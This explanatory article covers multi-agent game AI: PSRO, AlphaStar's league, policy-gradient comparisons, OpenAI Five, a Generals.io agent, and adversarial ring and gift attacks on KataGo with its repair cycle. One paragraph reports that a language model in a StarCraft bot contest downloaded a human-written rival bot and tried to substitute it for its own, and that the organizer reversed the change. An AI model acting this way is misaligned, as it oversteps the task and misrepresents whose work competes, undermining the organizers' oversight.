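Double oracle finds the moves in the same order as plain self-play, but it still has rock in its population when it adds scissors, so the equilibrium can account for scissors losing to rock. The mixture is just as exploitable in round 2 as in round 1, so the method can add useful strategies for a while without becoming harder to exploit.

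In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium. A best response that improves a player's payoff can't already be in the population, because the players' current mixtures are an equilibrium among the strategies there. Every round before the last therefore adds a new strategy, so the process must end. It ends when neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, which means the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium.

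In the worst case, the population has to include every strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. That would be infeasible in a large game, but equilibria often use only a small part of the possible strategies.

### Replacing the exact best response with a trained one

Nobody can compute an exact best response in StarCraft. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains a neural network to approximate one.

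PSRO starts with a policy that plays at random. In each round, a new network plays many games against frozen opponents drawn from the current mixture. Because these opponents don't change, ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can train the network. The new network then joins the population and plays the other members. The program adds the results to a table and uses it to compute the next mixture.

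The mixture doesn't have to be an equilibrium. If it contains only the newest policy, PSRO trains each policy as a best response to the previous one, and training can cycle through the same strategies. If it weights all policies equally, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play, and with an equilibrium mixture it becomes a form of double oracle.

An equilibrium mixture gives some policies zero probability, so the new network gets no practice against them and may play badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy at least a small probability. KataGo's training had a similar gap, since self-play hardly ever produced the large rings that opponents later used to beat it.

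A trained best response weakens the guarantee. Suppose the new network gains an average of g against the current mixture, while a perfect opponent would gain g + δ. The mixture's exploitability is g + δ, but the researchers know only g. If the network gains nothing, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or training may have missed a strategy that beats it. The results table also contains sampling error because it comes from a limited number of games.

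PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Each round requires training another network, which may have to relearn basic skills from scratch. With K policies for each of n players, the table has K^n entries, so a hundred policies per player means 10,000 entries for two players and a trillion for six. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a parallel version that doesn't store the table. It trains a fixed number of networks at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the others.

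Developers can also train a single exploiter alongside the main program. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a program that estimates the payoff of every pair of actions in the current situation. The main player follows the equilibrium of this small table of payoffs, while the exploiter learns the best reply to the main player. Related methods provably find an approximate equilibrium when the game is small enough to store a separate value for every situation, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

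### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's developers trained 12 agents at the same time and regularly saved frozen copies of them as opponents. They called this population the league, and it contained almost 900 players by the end of training.

| Type of agent | Number | Trains against | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | current main agents and all past players, with extra games against past exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | never |
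| Main exploiters | 3 | current main agents, with earlier versions as practice | whenever a copy joins the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | all past players | 25% of the time when a copy joins the league |

The league had one main agent for each of the game's three races. A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of its games or reached its time limit. It then restarted from an early network that imitated human players, and looked for another weakness. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Neither kind of exploiter had to play well in general, much like the program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

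When agent A needed an opponent from the league, the program picked player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidates C. With f(x) = (1 − x)^p, A mostly meets players it struggles against, and a larger p makes this preference stronger. With f(x) = x(1 − x), it mostly meets players near its own level, which is more useful for an agent that would otherwise lose nearly every game. Here is an example with four candidates and p = 2.

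| A's win rate against the candidate | Equal choice | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

This weighting matters most when only one opponent knows a successful exploit. Suppose A beats 899 players 95% of the time but wins only 10% of its games against the 900th. If A chose opponents uniformly at random, it would face that player in about 0.1% of its games, and those losses would have little effect on its training. If it chose them in proportion to (1 − x)², where x is its win rate against each opponent, it would face that player in about 26% of its games.

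Vinyals and colleagues tested what the exploiters contributed, again with one map and one race. The last column shows how well each league does against a rival league when both use their best mixtures of players.

| League | Main agent's rating | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

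The total gain of 284 points corresponds to scoring about 67% against the agent trained without exploiters, according to the paper's rating formula, which uses *e* where the usual Elo formula has 10. But the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from an earlier full training run, so the test may favor agents that trained against such opponents.

Over the full training run, the main agents also got better at beating 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league, such as an early attack with defensive cannons. This suggests that the training carried over to strategies the agents hadn't faced in that form. But the researchers picked these strategies by hand, so the test doesn't show how AlphaStar would handle a strategy nobody had thought of.

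Main exploiters became less successful as training went on. The main agents may have had fewer weaknesses by then, or an exploiter may not have had enough time to find the remaining ones before it restarted. The program that beat KataGo needed about a million games, and an exploiter that stopped training early would have missed the ring attack.

Training on human games made an even bigger difference than training against exploiters. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. Later training penalized it for moving too far from human play and rewarded it for following openings people had used.

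| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| Also a penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
| Also rewards for following human strategies | 1540 |

Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent used to fighting with ground units will play worse when it first tries aircraft. To benefit, it has to build aircraft and use them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Exploiters that started from scratch would have had the same difficulty. Human games gave the league strategies that its agents might never have found.

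This kind of training works best when one side's loss is the other's gain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains that in cooperative games, an agent rewarded for lowering its partner's score can sabotage their shared task, and the partner learns nothing useful from that.

### Population-based training

Population-based training also uses many agents, but mainly to tune the settings of the learning process, such as how much a network changes after each batch of games. The agents train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, the weaker agents copy the stronger ones, and the program makes small random changes to the copied settings.

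DeepMind used this method to train agents that reached human level at Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. The agents played against each other, and the training program also adjusted their rewards for events during the game, because the final result gives little information about which earlier actions helped.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that keep training a whole population from methods like PSRO, which add one new policy at a time. Continued training can improve every agent, but it doesn't ensure that they play differently. If most of them copy the same successful agent, a large population may cover few more strategies than self-play would. AlphaStar addressed this by training its exploiters for different goals from its main agents.

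### A challenge from simpler methods

Ataraxos and a study that Rudolph and colleagues presented at a conference in April 2026 are both evidence that policy gradient methods work in games with hidden information. The study found that these methods, when properly tuned, do at least as well as several specialized methods. Samuel Sokota, who worked on both, told MIT that the field hadn't done the engineering needed to evaluate the specialized methods rigorously.

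Earlier researchers had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games, or played programs against each other in large ones, where cycles make the results hard to interpret. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact best responses in five games with 6 million to 27 million information sets. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. All four use 3×3 boards and hide each player's moves from the other. In one version of each game, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell chooses again, and in the other, the player loses the turn. The fifth game is liar's dice, in which players make increasingly high claims about a set of dice, only some of which they can see.

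Exploitability here is the average score a perfect opponent would get against a program, playing equally often in each seat. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, so an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0, and a program that loses every game to the perfect opponent has an exploitability of 1.

The researchers compared three general policy gradient methods with four others: PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play, a method based on counterfactual regret minimization, and the method behind DeepNash. For each method in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs per combination. They then ran the five best combinations ten more times each. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

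None of the four specialized methods outperformed the general ones. The neural version of fictitious play and DeepNash's method sometimes came close, but the method based on regret was never competitive. PSRO did badly in most cases. In each of the four board games, half of the PSRO settings tested produced an exploitability of 0.98 or higher. Giving each new policy more training didn't help. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

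One of the general methods, magnetic mirror descent, shows how policy gradients can avoid going in circles. At each step, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

Here q(A) is the estimated value of action A, π_t is the current policy, ρ is a fixed reference policy, and KL measures how different two policies are. The first term favors actions that seem to win. The second keeps the policy close to the reference, and so usually fairly random, and the third prevents sudden changes. In rock-paper-scissors, a program would move only part of the way from rock toward paper, with a constant pull toward playing all three equally.

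Other policy gradient methods have similar features, but programmers usually set the reward for randomness too low for these games. The best values in the experiments were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software packages default to values between 0 and 0.01. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) adds some theoretical support, with the first proof that self-play with a policy gradient method can approach an equilibrium of a game with such a penalty added. The proof applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one.

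So a population isn't always necessary, but the experiments don't show that it's useless. Rudolph and colleagues tested the original version of PSRO, but none of its dozens of successors and not AlphaStar's league. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all the methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The games they tested are short enough that a fairly random policy will try most lines of play. In StarCraft, random play is much less likely to produce a complete new strategy, so exploiters and human examples may be more valuable there.

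### Fighting games

Fighting games are closer to StarCraft in this respect. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) provides tools for training and testing agents in five of these games, including Street Fighter II and Mortal Kombat. The study appears in Ding's 2026 thesis, but it predates the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues and so isn't a response to it.

The agents see the screen as an image of 128 by 100 pixels. They have to time their attacks, punish an opponent who is slow to recover from a move, and deal with characters that have different strengths. The researchers provided versions of PSRO and AlphaStar's league, along with tests of average strength and exploitability. As in Go, an exploitability test can reveal a weakness but can't prove there are none.

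The agents couldn't learn to play well from wins and losses alone, so the researchers also rewarded them for damaging the opponent and penalized them for taking damage. Special moves require an exact sequence of buttons, which the agents struggled to discover from scratch, so the researchers let them perform each move with a single action.

Ding concludes that existing methods are still limited in two-player games that combine screen images, many possible strategies and a lack of human examples. This fits AlphaStar's results when it trained without human games. An exploiter can expose a weakness only if it plays well enough to reach it, and learning to do so in a complicated game may take more practice than its developers can provide.

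## Learned policies in real-time games

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and a recent program for the browser game Generals.io all play in real time without search. People beat a prototype of AlphaStar and won repeatedly against OpenAI Five within weeks of the victories that made those two programs famous. The Generals.io program stayed at the top of the game's public ranking for two months, although it never changed and its two strongest human opponents knew it was a bot.

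### Why these programs act without search

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or once every 0.13 seconds. It makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each decision, the program chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions for each hero (character). With 8,000 options, seven decisions in a row take less than a second and allow about 2 × 10^27 sequences, even if the other nine heroes stand still. In chess, with about 35 legal moves per turn, seven moves can settle a game but allow only about 64 billion sequences.

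StarCraft II has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, because a player can give any of several hundred orders to any group of units, with a choice of targets.

Both sides also act at the same time and see only part of the map, so a program that searched would need to find a mixture of actions instead of a single best reply. Ataraxos can search despite hidden information in Stratego, but players take turns in that game, so its opponent waits while it searches.

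Time is less of an obstacle in Generals.io, where a turn lasts half a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their network needs 32 milliseconds per turn on a laptop. It could therefore run about 14 more times each turn, far too few for the roughly 1,000 continuations Ataraxos uses per move. A powerful graphics chip could run it many more times, so leaving out search was partly a choice.

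### What the network receives and returns

These programs all receive game data directly instead of looking at the screen. AlphaStar receives an overview map and a list of visible units with their properties. It returns the type of action, the units to carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before acting again. OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 numbers describing what its team can see. Five copies of the same 159-million-parameter network control one hero each. Hand-written scripts choose the heroes' purchases and control the courier that delivers them.

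A network that received only the current view would lose track of an enemy army as soon as it disappeared into the fog. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five therefore use recurrent networks, which pass information from each step to the next. The Generals.io program has no memory of this kind, so its designers feed it a record of the game so far, including where it last saw enemy armies and how large they were.

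### Speed can hide weak decisions

Real-time games reward fast action and perception, so a program can win without making better decisions than its opponent. In its first matches against professionals, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, the usual measure of speed in StarCraft, while its opponent Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz averaged 390. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concludes that the program won through better strategy rather than faster clicking or a better view of the game.

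Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what each player's actions were for. In the game Korzekwa examined most closely, MaNa's fastest bursts came early, when he was switching between groups of his own units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle and included no wasted actions. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it had a five-second burst in combat at nearly 500 actions per minute or more. In 15 games between human professionals, combat peaks were usually between 200 and 350, and nobody clearly reached AlphaStar's speed. The human figures are rough because Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, but the gap is large.

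AlphaStar also received information about everything visible to its units at once, while people have to move a camera around the map. OpenAI Five had a similar advantage because it received all the available information at every step, while a person has to click to find some of it. OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see.

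In a real-time game, people may see exactly what a program does wrong and still be too slow to take advantage, which makes it harder to tell how well the program would stand up to a counter-strategy. DeepMind later gave AlphaStar a camera and limited it to 22 actions every five seconds, though each could count as up to three on the game's own counter. Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who had advised on the limits, told DeepMind that the result felt fair. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained with a higher limit played worse, possibly because they spent their training perfecting control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

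### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0, though TLO was not playing his usual race, and then beat MaNa 5–0. DeepMind used a different agent from its league in each game, so what a player learned about one agent might not have applied to the next. These results are therefore very weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against people who had adapted to it.

In January 2019 MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar that had to use an in-game camera and had trained for only seven days. He kept raiding its base from a flying transport, a tactic players call harassment. AlphaStar managed its army so badly in response that he had time to build a force that the units it relied on most couldn't handle.

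Korzekwa considers three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa: the camera made the game too hard for the program, it hadn't trained long enough, or all the agents had exploitable flaws and MaNa had learned how to find them. Korzekwa favors the first two. The agents that beat MaNa had won 94% of their games against agents with about as much training as the prototype. But DeepMind rated the prototype almost as highly as a version without the camera, and later versions made similar mistakes. In games that people believed they had played against AlphaStar, it blocked itself into its own base, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks, and stuck with tactics that were failing.

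Those games came from an experiment on the public European ladder, where AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. After 30 games with each of the three races, its final version placed above 99.8% of ranked players with each race. This is high average strength, but not dominance over the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues say they chose these conditions to measure strength, and that the games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. MaNa said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

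### OpenAI Five in public

OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in August 2018. The Wire reported that its heroes seemed to avoid splitting up, although the map is so large that a team has to spread out to keep an advantage. OpenAI blamed too little training, bugs and the remaining scripted parts. After a match earlier that month, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quoted the view that nobody could beat the program on mechanical skill, and that a team would have to use fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways.

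In April 2019 an improved version of OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a reduced game with 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot, so it let anyone play against OpenAI Five for just over three days to find out whether the same was true of the new program. Irpan (2019) predicted beforehand that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, a trick that works because the opponent doesn't know how to respond.

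OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Berner and colleagues count as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, including some that people left before play had properly started. Excluding abandoned games raises the program's loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%. Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, was the first to beat it, after 459 games.

One team beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots ten times in a row. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says three other teams won three in a row, but there can't have been more than two if 29 teams shared 42 wins. The ten-game streak is unlikely to be luck, since a team with an even chance in each game would win ten straight only about once in a thousand attempts. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off learning, so a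 team could repeat whatever had worked.

ONE Esports describes the plan behind the streak:

- The players avoided group fights and attacked buildings along one of the map's three lanes instead.
- They killed the program's "creeps", the computer-controlled soldiers that march down each lane. Buildings are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby, so this protected their own base.
- They used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings, because the program had not learned to deal with it properly.
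- They bought items that damage buildings and quickly destroyed the Ancient, the structure that decides the game, which OpenAI Five was slow to defend.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five already preferred group fights early in training, when it fell far behind if the other team avoided them, and that later versions still relied on them heavily. Because both sides in self-play shared this preference, the program probably got too little practice against teams that avoided group fights, even though a fifth of its training games were against older versions of itself. This fits the coverage explanation, although nobody counted such games in the training data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but said the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

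GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that Brockman also said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. That seems right, because most of the people who beat the bot were in the game's highest rank. Although OpenAI Five was dominant on average, players shared its weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, and within three days at least one team went from looking for a plan to winning every time.

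### The Generals.io agent

In a two-player game of Generals.io, each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. The general and any captured castles each produce one unit every second turn, and every square a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns. On each turn, each player can move one army to a neighboring square. When opposing armies meet, the smaller is subtracted from the larger. The player who captures the enemy general wins. Players see only their own squares and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows the opponent's total army and land.

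The network has 15 million parameters, about a tenth as many as OpenAI Five. It divides the board into blocks of 3 by 3 squares and compares them with one another. It also receives the last 512 values of the opponent's army and land totals, which help it infer what is happening in the fog. For each square, it assigns a probability to each of nine options: pass, or move either half or nearly all of the army there in one of four directions.

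Straka and colleagues trained the agent for seven days on four GPUs. It started from random play and learned only from wins and losses, without human games. Its only opponent was the current version of itself, with no exploiters or past versions. Random players almost never find the enemy general on a full board, so the two generals began 2 to 6 squares apart, and the distance grew as the network improved.

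The new agent learned through the kind of self-play that left AlphaStar's test agents losing more than half their games to some earlier version. Rewarding it for keeping its play somewhat random may have helped, as may deploying a network whose parameters were averaged over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaging preserves responses to opponents that the newest version no longer meets. At the end of training, the averaged network was 32 Elo points stronger than the newest version, but nobody measured whether it was also harder to exploit.

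Human players found a counter-strategy to an earlier Generals.io agent, which Straka and Schmid trained on human games and then through self-play (*Artificial Generals Intelligence*, 2025). *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) reports that self-play always produced an extremely aggressive style. This style took the earlier agent into the top 100, but it lost to players who could defend and build a lasting advantage. Adding rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, and a pool of past versions as opponents, got it into the top 25, though it still won only about 10% of its games against the very best players. The new agent was trained without these additions and on far more games. More training may have removed the weakness, but the network and much else changed too.

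### Two months on the ladder

Between 8 April and 8 June 2026, the agent played 1,147 rated games under two accounts, using exactly the same parameters throughout. It won 946 of them, or 82.5%, and one of its accounts finished first in all ten weekly standings. These are its results against people:

| Opponents | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 100 and above | 110 | 48 | 70% |
| Rated 90–99 | 263 | 67 | 80% |
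| Rated 80–89 | 198 | 37 | 84% |
| Rated below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88% |
| Mithraaaa (to 20 September) | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu (to 20 September) | 32 | 18 | 64% |

The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time, and shimatetsu shares the highest rating any human reached in those two months. The game limits both sides to one move per half-second turn, so the agent can't win a battle by issuing several times as many orders as its opponent, as AlphaStar could, though it still never misclicks or loses count.

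Nobody who played this agent at least ten times won more games than they lost, which suggests that lasting dominance doesn't require search, a league or regular updates. Mithraaaa, who had the best chance to learn how it played, lost 184 of 249 games over the two months, and Kongbai lost 112 of 130. OpenAI Five's opponents had only three days, while these players had two months and could watch recordings of every game. However, they had no prize to play for, and the matchmaking system decided when they met the agent.

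People won 192 of 1,069 games, including 12% of those in which they were rated below 80. Some of the agent's losses are probably bad luck, because Generals.io players can gamble by sending an army into the fog and happen to find the enemy general. A top chess engine that lost this often to ordinary players would clearly have a flaw. The agent's win rate also falls steadily as opponents get stronger, which looks more like the effect of ordinary skill than of a secret trick. But a table of results can't show whether the same mistake decided many of the lost games.

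Straka and colleagues don't report how the agent's win rate changed over time, which would be the most direct evidence of whether people adapted. In the weekly standings, its lead grew from at most 13 points in the first seven weeks to between 17 and 20 in the last three. The lead could have grown without the agent winning more often, because ratings on this site also rise as uncertainty about a player's strength falls, and different people were in second place from week to week. After the two months, the same version won 12 of 15 games against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, compared with 72% before. This gives no sign of a decline, but 15 games are too few to rule one out.

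The recordings are dated, so anyone could calculate the missing trend. Mithraaaa's games alone would be enough to detect a large change. Splitting the 249 games into an earlier and a later half gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the difference, so a drop of 12 points or more would probably be detectable.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has reported training an exploiter against the Generals.io agent. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed until researchers trained a program to find it, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The same share for the Generals.io agent would take about a day on the four chips used to train it. Straka has published the agent and a very fast simulator, so trying such an attack would take few resources. Other people have already used them to build their own bots, and Straka writes that the agent has since slipped to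 second place on the ladder. Losing first place to a stronger program doesn't show that a counter-strategy exists, but it does show how quickly others could use the code.

Generals.io is also much smaller than Dota 2 or StarCraft II. It has one kind of unit and no heroes or items, so self-play probably covers more of what a person might try. Fewer people are looking for weaknesses, too. Generals.io has several thousand players a week, while Dota 2 averaged at least half a million concurrent players between 2013 and 2019 and offered more than $35 million in prizes at its 2019 championship. The agent is good evidence that a frozen policy without search can hold off the best human players of a small real-time game for months. No program has faced a test of that length in a game as large as Dota 2.

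## Updating the AI after opponents find a weakness

The Generals.io agent used the same parameters for two months, so whatever an opponent learned about it in April still applied in June. Developers can remove that advantage by changing a program after it loses. KataGo's developers have done this since 2022, but every time researchers trained an attacker against a repaired version of its official network, the attacker beat it.

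### The repair cycle

A repair usually has five steps:

1. Find the weakness. Go players help with this by posting positions that KataGo misreads on a Discord server, according to an interview published by Lantz.
2. Turn it into training data. Developers can start practice games from positions they set up by hand, or have the program play the opponent that beat it.
3. Retrain the program on a mixture of the new data and ordinary games.
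4. Check that it still plays well in other situations.
5. Release the new version.

The fourth step matters because retraining can damage old skills. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers a network tuned only on 9×9 boards, which is among the strongest at that size but can no longer judge positions on other sizes well. For *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried several mixtures of ordinary self-play and games against an attacker before retraining KataGo. When self-play made up 80% of the data or less, the network often became much weaker against a frozen copy of itself. At 95% or more, it learned the defense more slowly, so they settled on about 90%.

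Opponents have unlimited time to find a weakness in a program that is never updated. The attacker that discovered KataGo's weakness needed about a million games, and an update partway through might have forced it to start again. But an update sets opponents back only if it affects the weakness they are learning to exploit. Between August and December 2023, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against the latest KataGo network, switching to newer networks as they came out, and it still learned to beat them.

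### Libratus's overnight repairs

Libratus, the poker bot that beat four specialists in 2017, went through most of this cycle automatically every night. Its precomputed strategy for the first two betting rounds included only some bet sizes, so opponents could look for bets that it rounded badly.

Each day the program counted how often the four players together had used each bet size in the first betting round. Brown and Sandholm had it choose common sizes that were far from any already in its strategy. Suppose the strategy included raises to 2, 3 and 4 big blinds, and the players raised to 2.5 in 300 hands and to 3.05 in 400. The program would probably choose 2.5, because rounding to the nearest size in the strategy changes that bet by 0.5 big blinds and changes the other by only 0.05. It chose three sizes a night, about as many as its computers could handle in 24 hours, so it could make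 at most 57 repairs in the 19 nights of a 20-day match.

The program then calculated a strategy for responding to each new bet size, much as it recalculated its strategy during play. If the calculation was accurate enough by morning, Libratus used the result whenever a player bet that amount or a similar one (Brown and Sandholm, *Libratus*).

Libratus used the players' bets only to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill. It filled them by calculating responses close to equilibrium, which don't depend on which hands these players raised with, so the repairs should work against anyone. It didn't try to exploit the players' mistakes because, according to Carnegie Mellon University, they could then have changed their play and exploited it in return.

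One version of the calculation came closer to exploiting an opponent's habit. Normally, the simulated opponent could choose a standard bet size as well as the new one, but this riskier version left out the standard option. Libratus used the result only if the real opponent bet the new size most of the time.

The benefit of these repairs may have been small, because the strategy already included many bet sizes in the early rounds. The method also worked because its designers knew what kind of weakness to look for. A program can easily detect a missing bet size and use game theory to calculate a response. KataGo's developers didn't know about the ring weakness until an attacker exploited it, and their network has to learn the general rule from examples.

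Language models that write game-playing programs could make much bigger changes between matches. In the StarSkirmish contest, each model has an hour to build a bot that plays StarCraft. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra struggled in a match on 2 October, then downloaded Stardust, which the organizer describes as the top-rated human-written bot, and tried to use it instead of its own. The organizer reversed the change. The attempt doesn't show whether Astra could have fixed the bot it had written.

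### Three attempts to protect a Go program

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against the ring attack. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add ring positions, many set up by hand, to self-play. The original attacker stopped winning, but retrained attackers beat the networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024.

The second defense was to train KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With 256 visits per move, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against that attacker, and it could still beat earlier attackers. The researchers then trained the attacker once more, against the final version of KataGo. It won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 42% at 65,536.

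The third defense was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which was also vulnerable to rings. *Vision transformer* rates this program just below superhuman at 32,768 visits.

The table gives training compute in days on one V100 chip, including the compute used to train any earlier network that training started from. The attackers always used 600 visits per move.

| Program under attack | Its training cost | Attack | Attacker's training cost | Attacker's win rate, by the program's visits |
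|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no repairs) | 21,681 | original ring | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | retrained ring | 3,378 | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | gift | 1,865 | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | retrained ring | 4,476 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | larger ring | 3,671 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
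| KataGo after nine rounds | 28,296 | ring from the arms race | 7,337 | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 28,296 | "atari" ring | 1,401 | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 28,296 | "stalling" ring | 2,434 | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 563 | retrained ring | 2,632 | 78% at 65,536 |

By these estimates, the original attack used 10% as much compute as training KataGo, compared with the 14% that Wang and colleagues calculated. The attacks on repaired versions used between 5% and 26% as much compute as training the programs they beat. The transformer's attacker took more compute to train than the transformer itself, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack to the transformer took only about 409 days of compute.

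The arms race also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, a drop of about 115 Elo points. Developers who want the strongest possible program for normal games might not accept that loss.

### The gift attack

One attacker beat the December 2023 network by exploiting the superko rule instead of using a ring. The rule prevents endless sequences of captures by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

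In the gift attack, KataGo adds a second stone to a single stone for no good reason, and the attacker captures both by playing one stone. KataGo can't immediately capture that stone because doing so would illegally repeat the position from before it added the second stone. The attacker then uses the space gained to save a group that should have died.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 on, KataGo repeatedly offered the attacker two stones. The first offers did no harm, but one at move 344 let the attacker save a large group, and another at move 366 decided the game.

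KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. But similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games where the rule makes no difference, and the network's predictions don't account for it. As with rings, ordinary self-play did little to train the network on the exception. Older networks misjudge the same positions, so the ring repairs probably didn't create this flaw. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search can find it more easily than the danger to a ring.

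Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original ring attack, also learned the gift attack. He won with it when KataGo played without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The researchers suspect that the attacker also has to keep KataGo from rating moves elsewhere on the board much higher, which takes more precision as KataGo searches more.

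He did better with the new rings. With one version of the attack, he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The repairs apparently made some ring attacks much harder for a person to carry out, but a person could still win with a better variant. He didn't try the larger ring on the May 2024 network, so these games don't show whether the next repair made that attack harder.

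### Did the repairs make KataGo safer?

Updates to KataGo clearly worked against known attacks. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Learning to stop a particular attack also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds of the arms race, retraining KataGo took 282 days of chip time, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

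It is less clear that each repair made the next attack harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, says that new attacks needed more computation than the attack on an unprotected KataGo. This is true of the ring attacks on KataGo that worked at high search, if we count all the training behind each attacker. But the researchers adapted these attackers from earlier ones instead of training them from scratch. The original attack took 2,223 days of chip time, and the adaptations to the May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 networks took another 1,155, 1,098 and 293 days respectively. The researchers think the last one needed so little computation partly because they had found a better training schedule, so it doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat.

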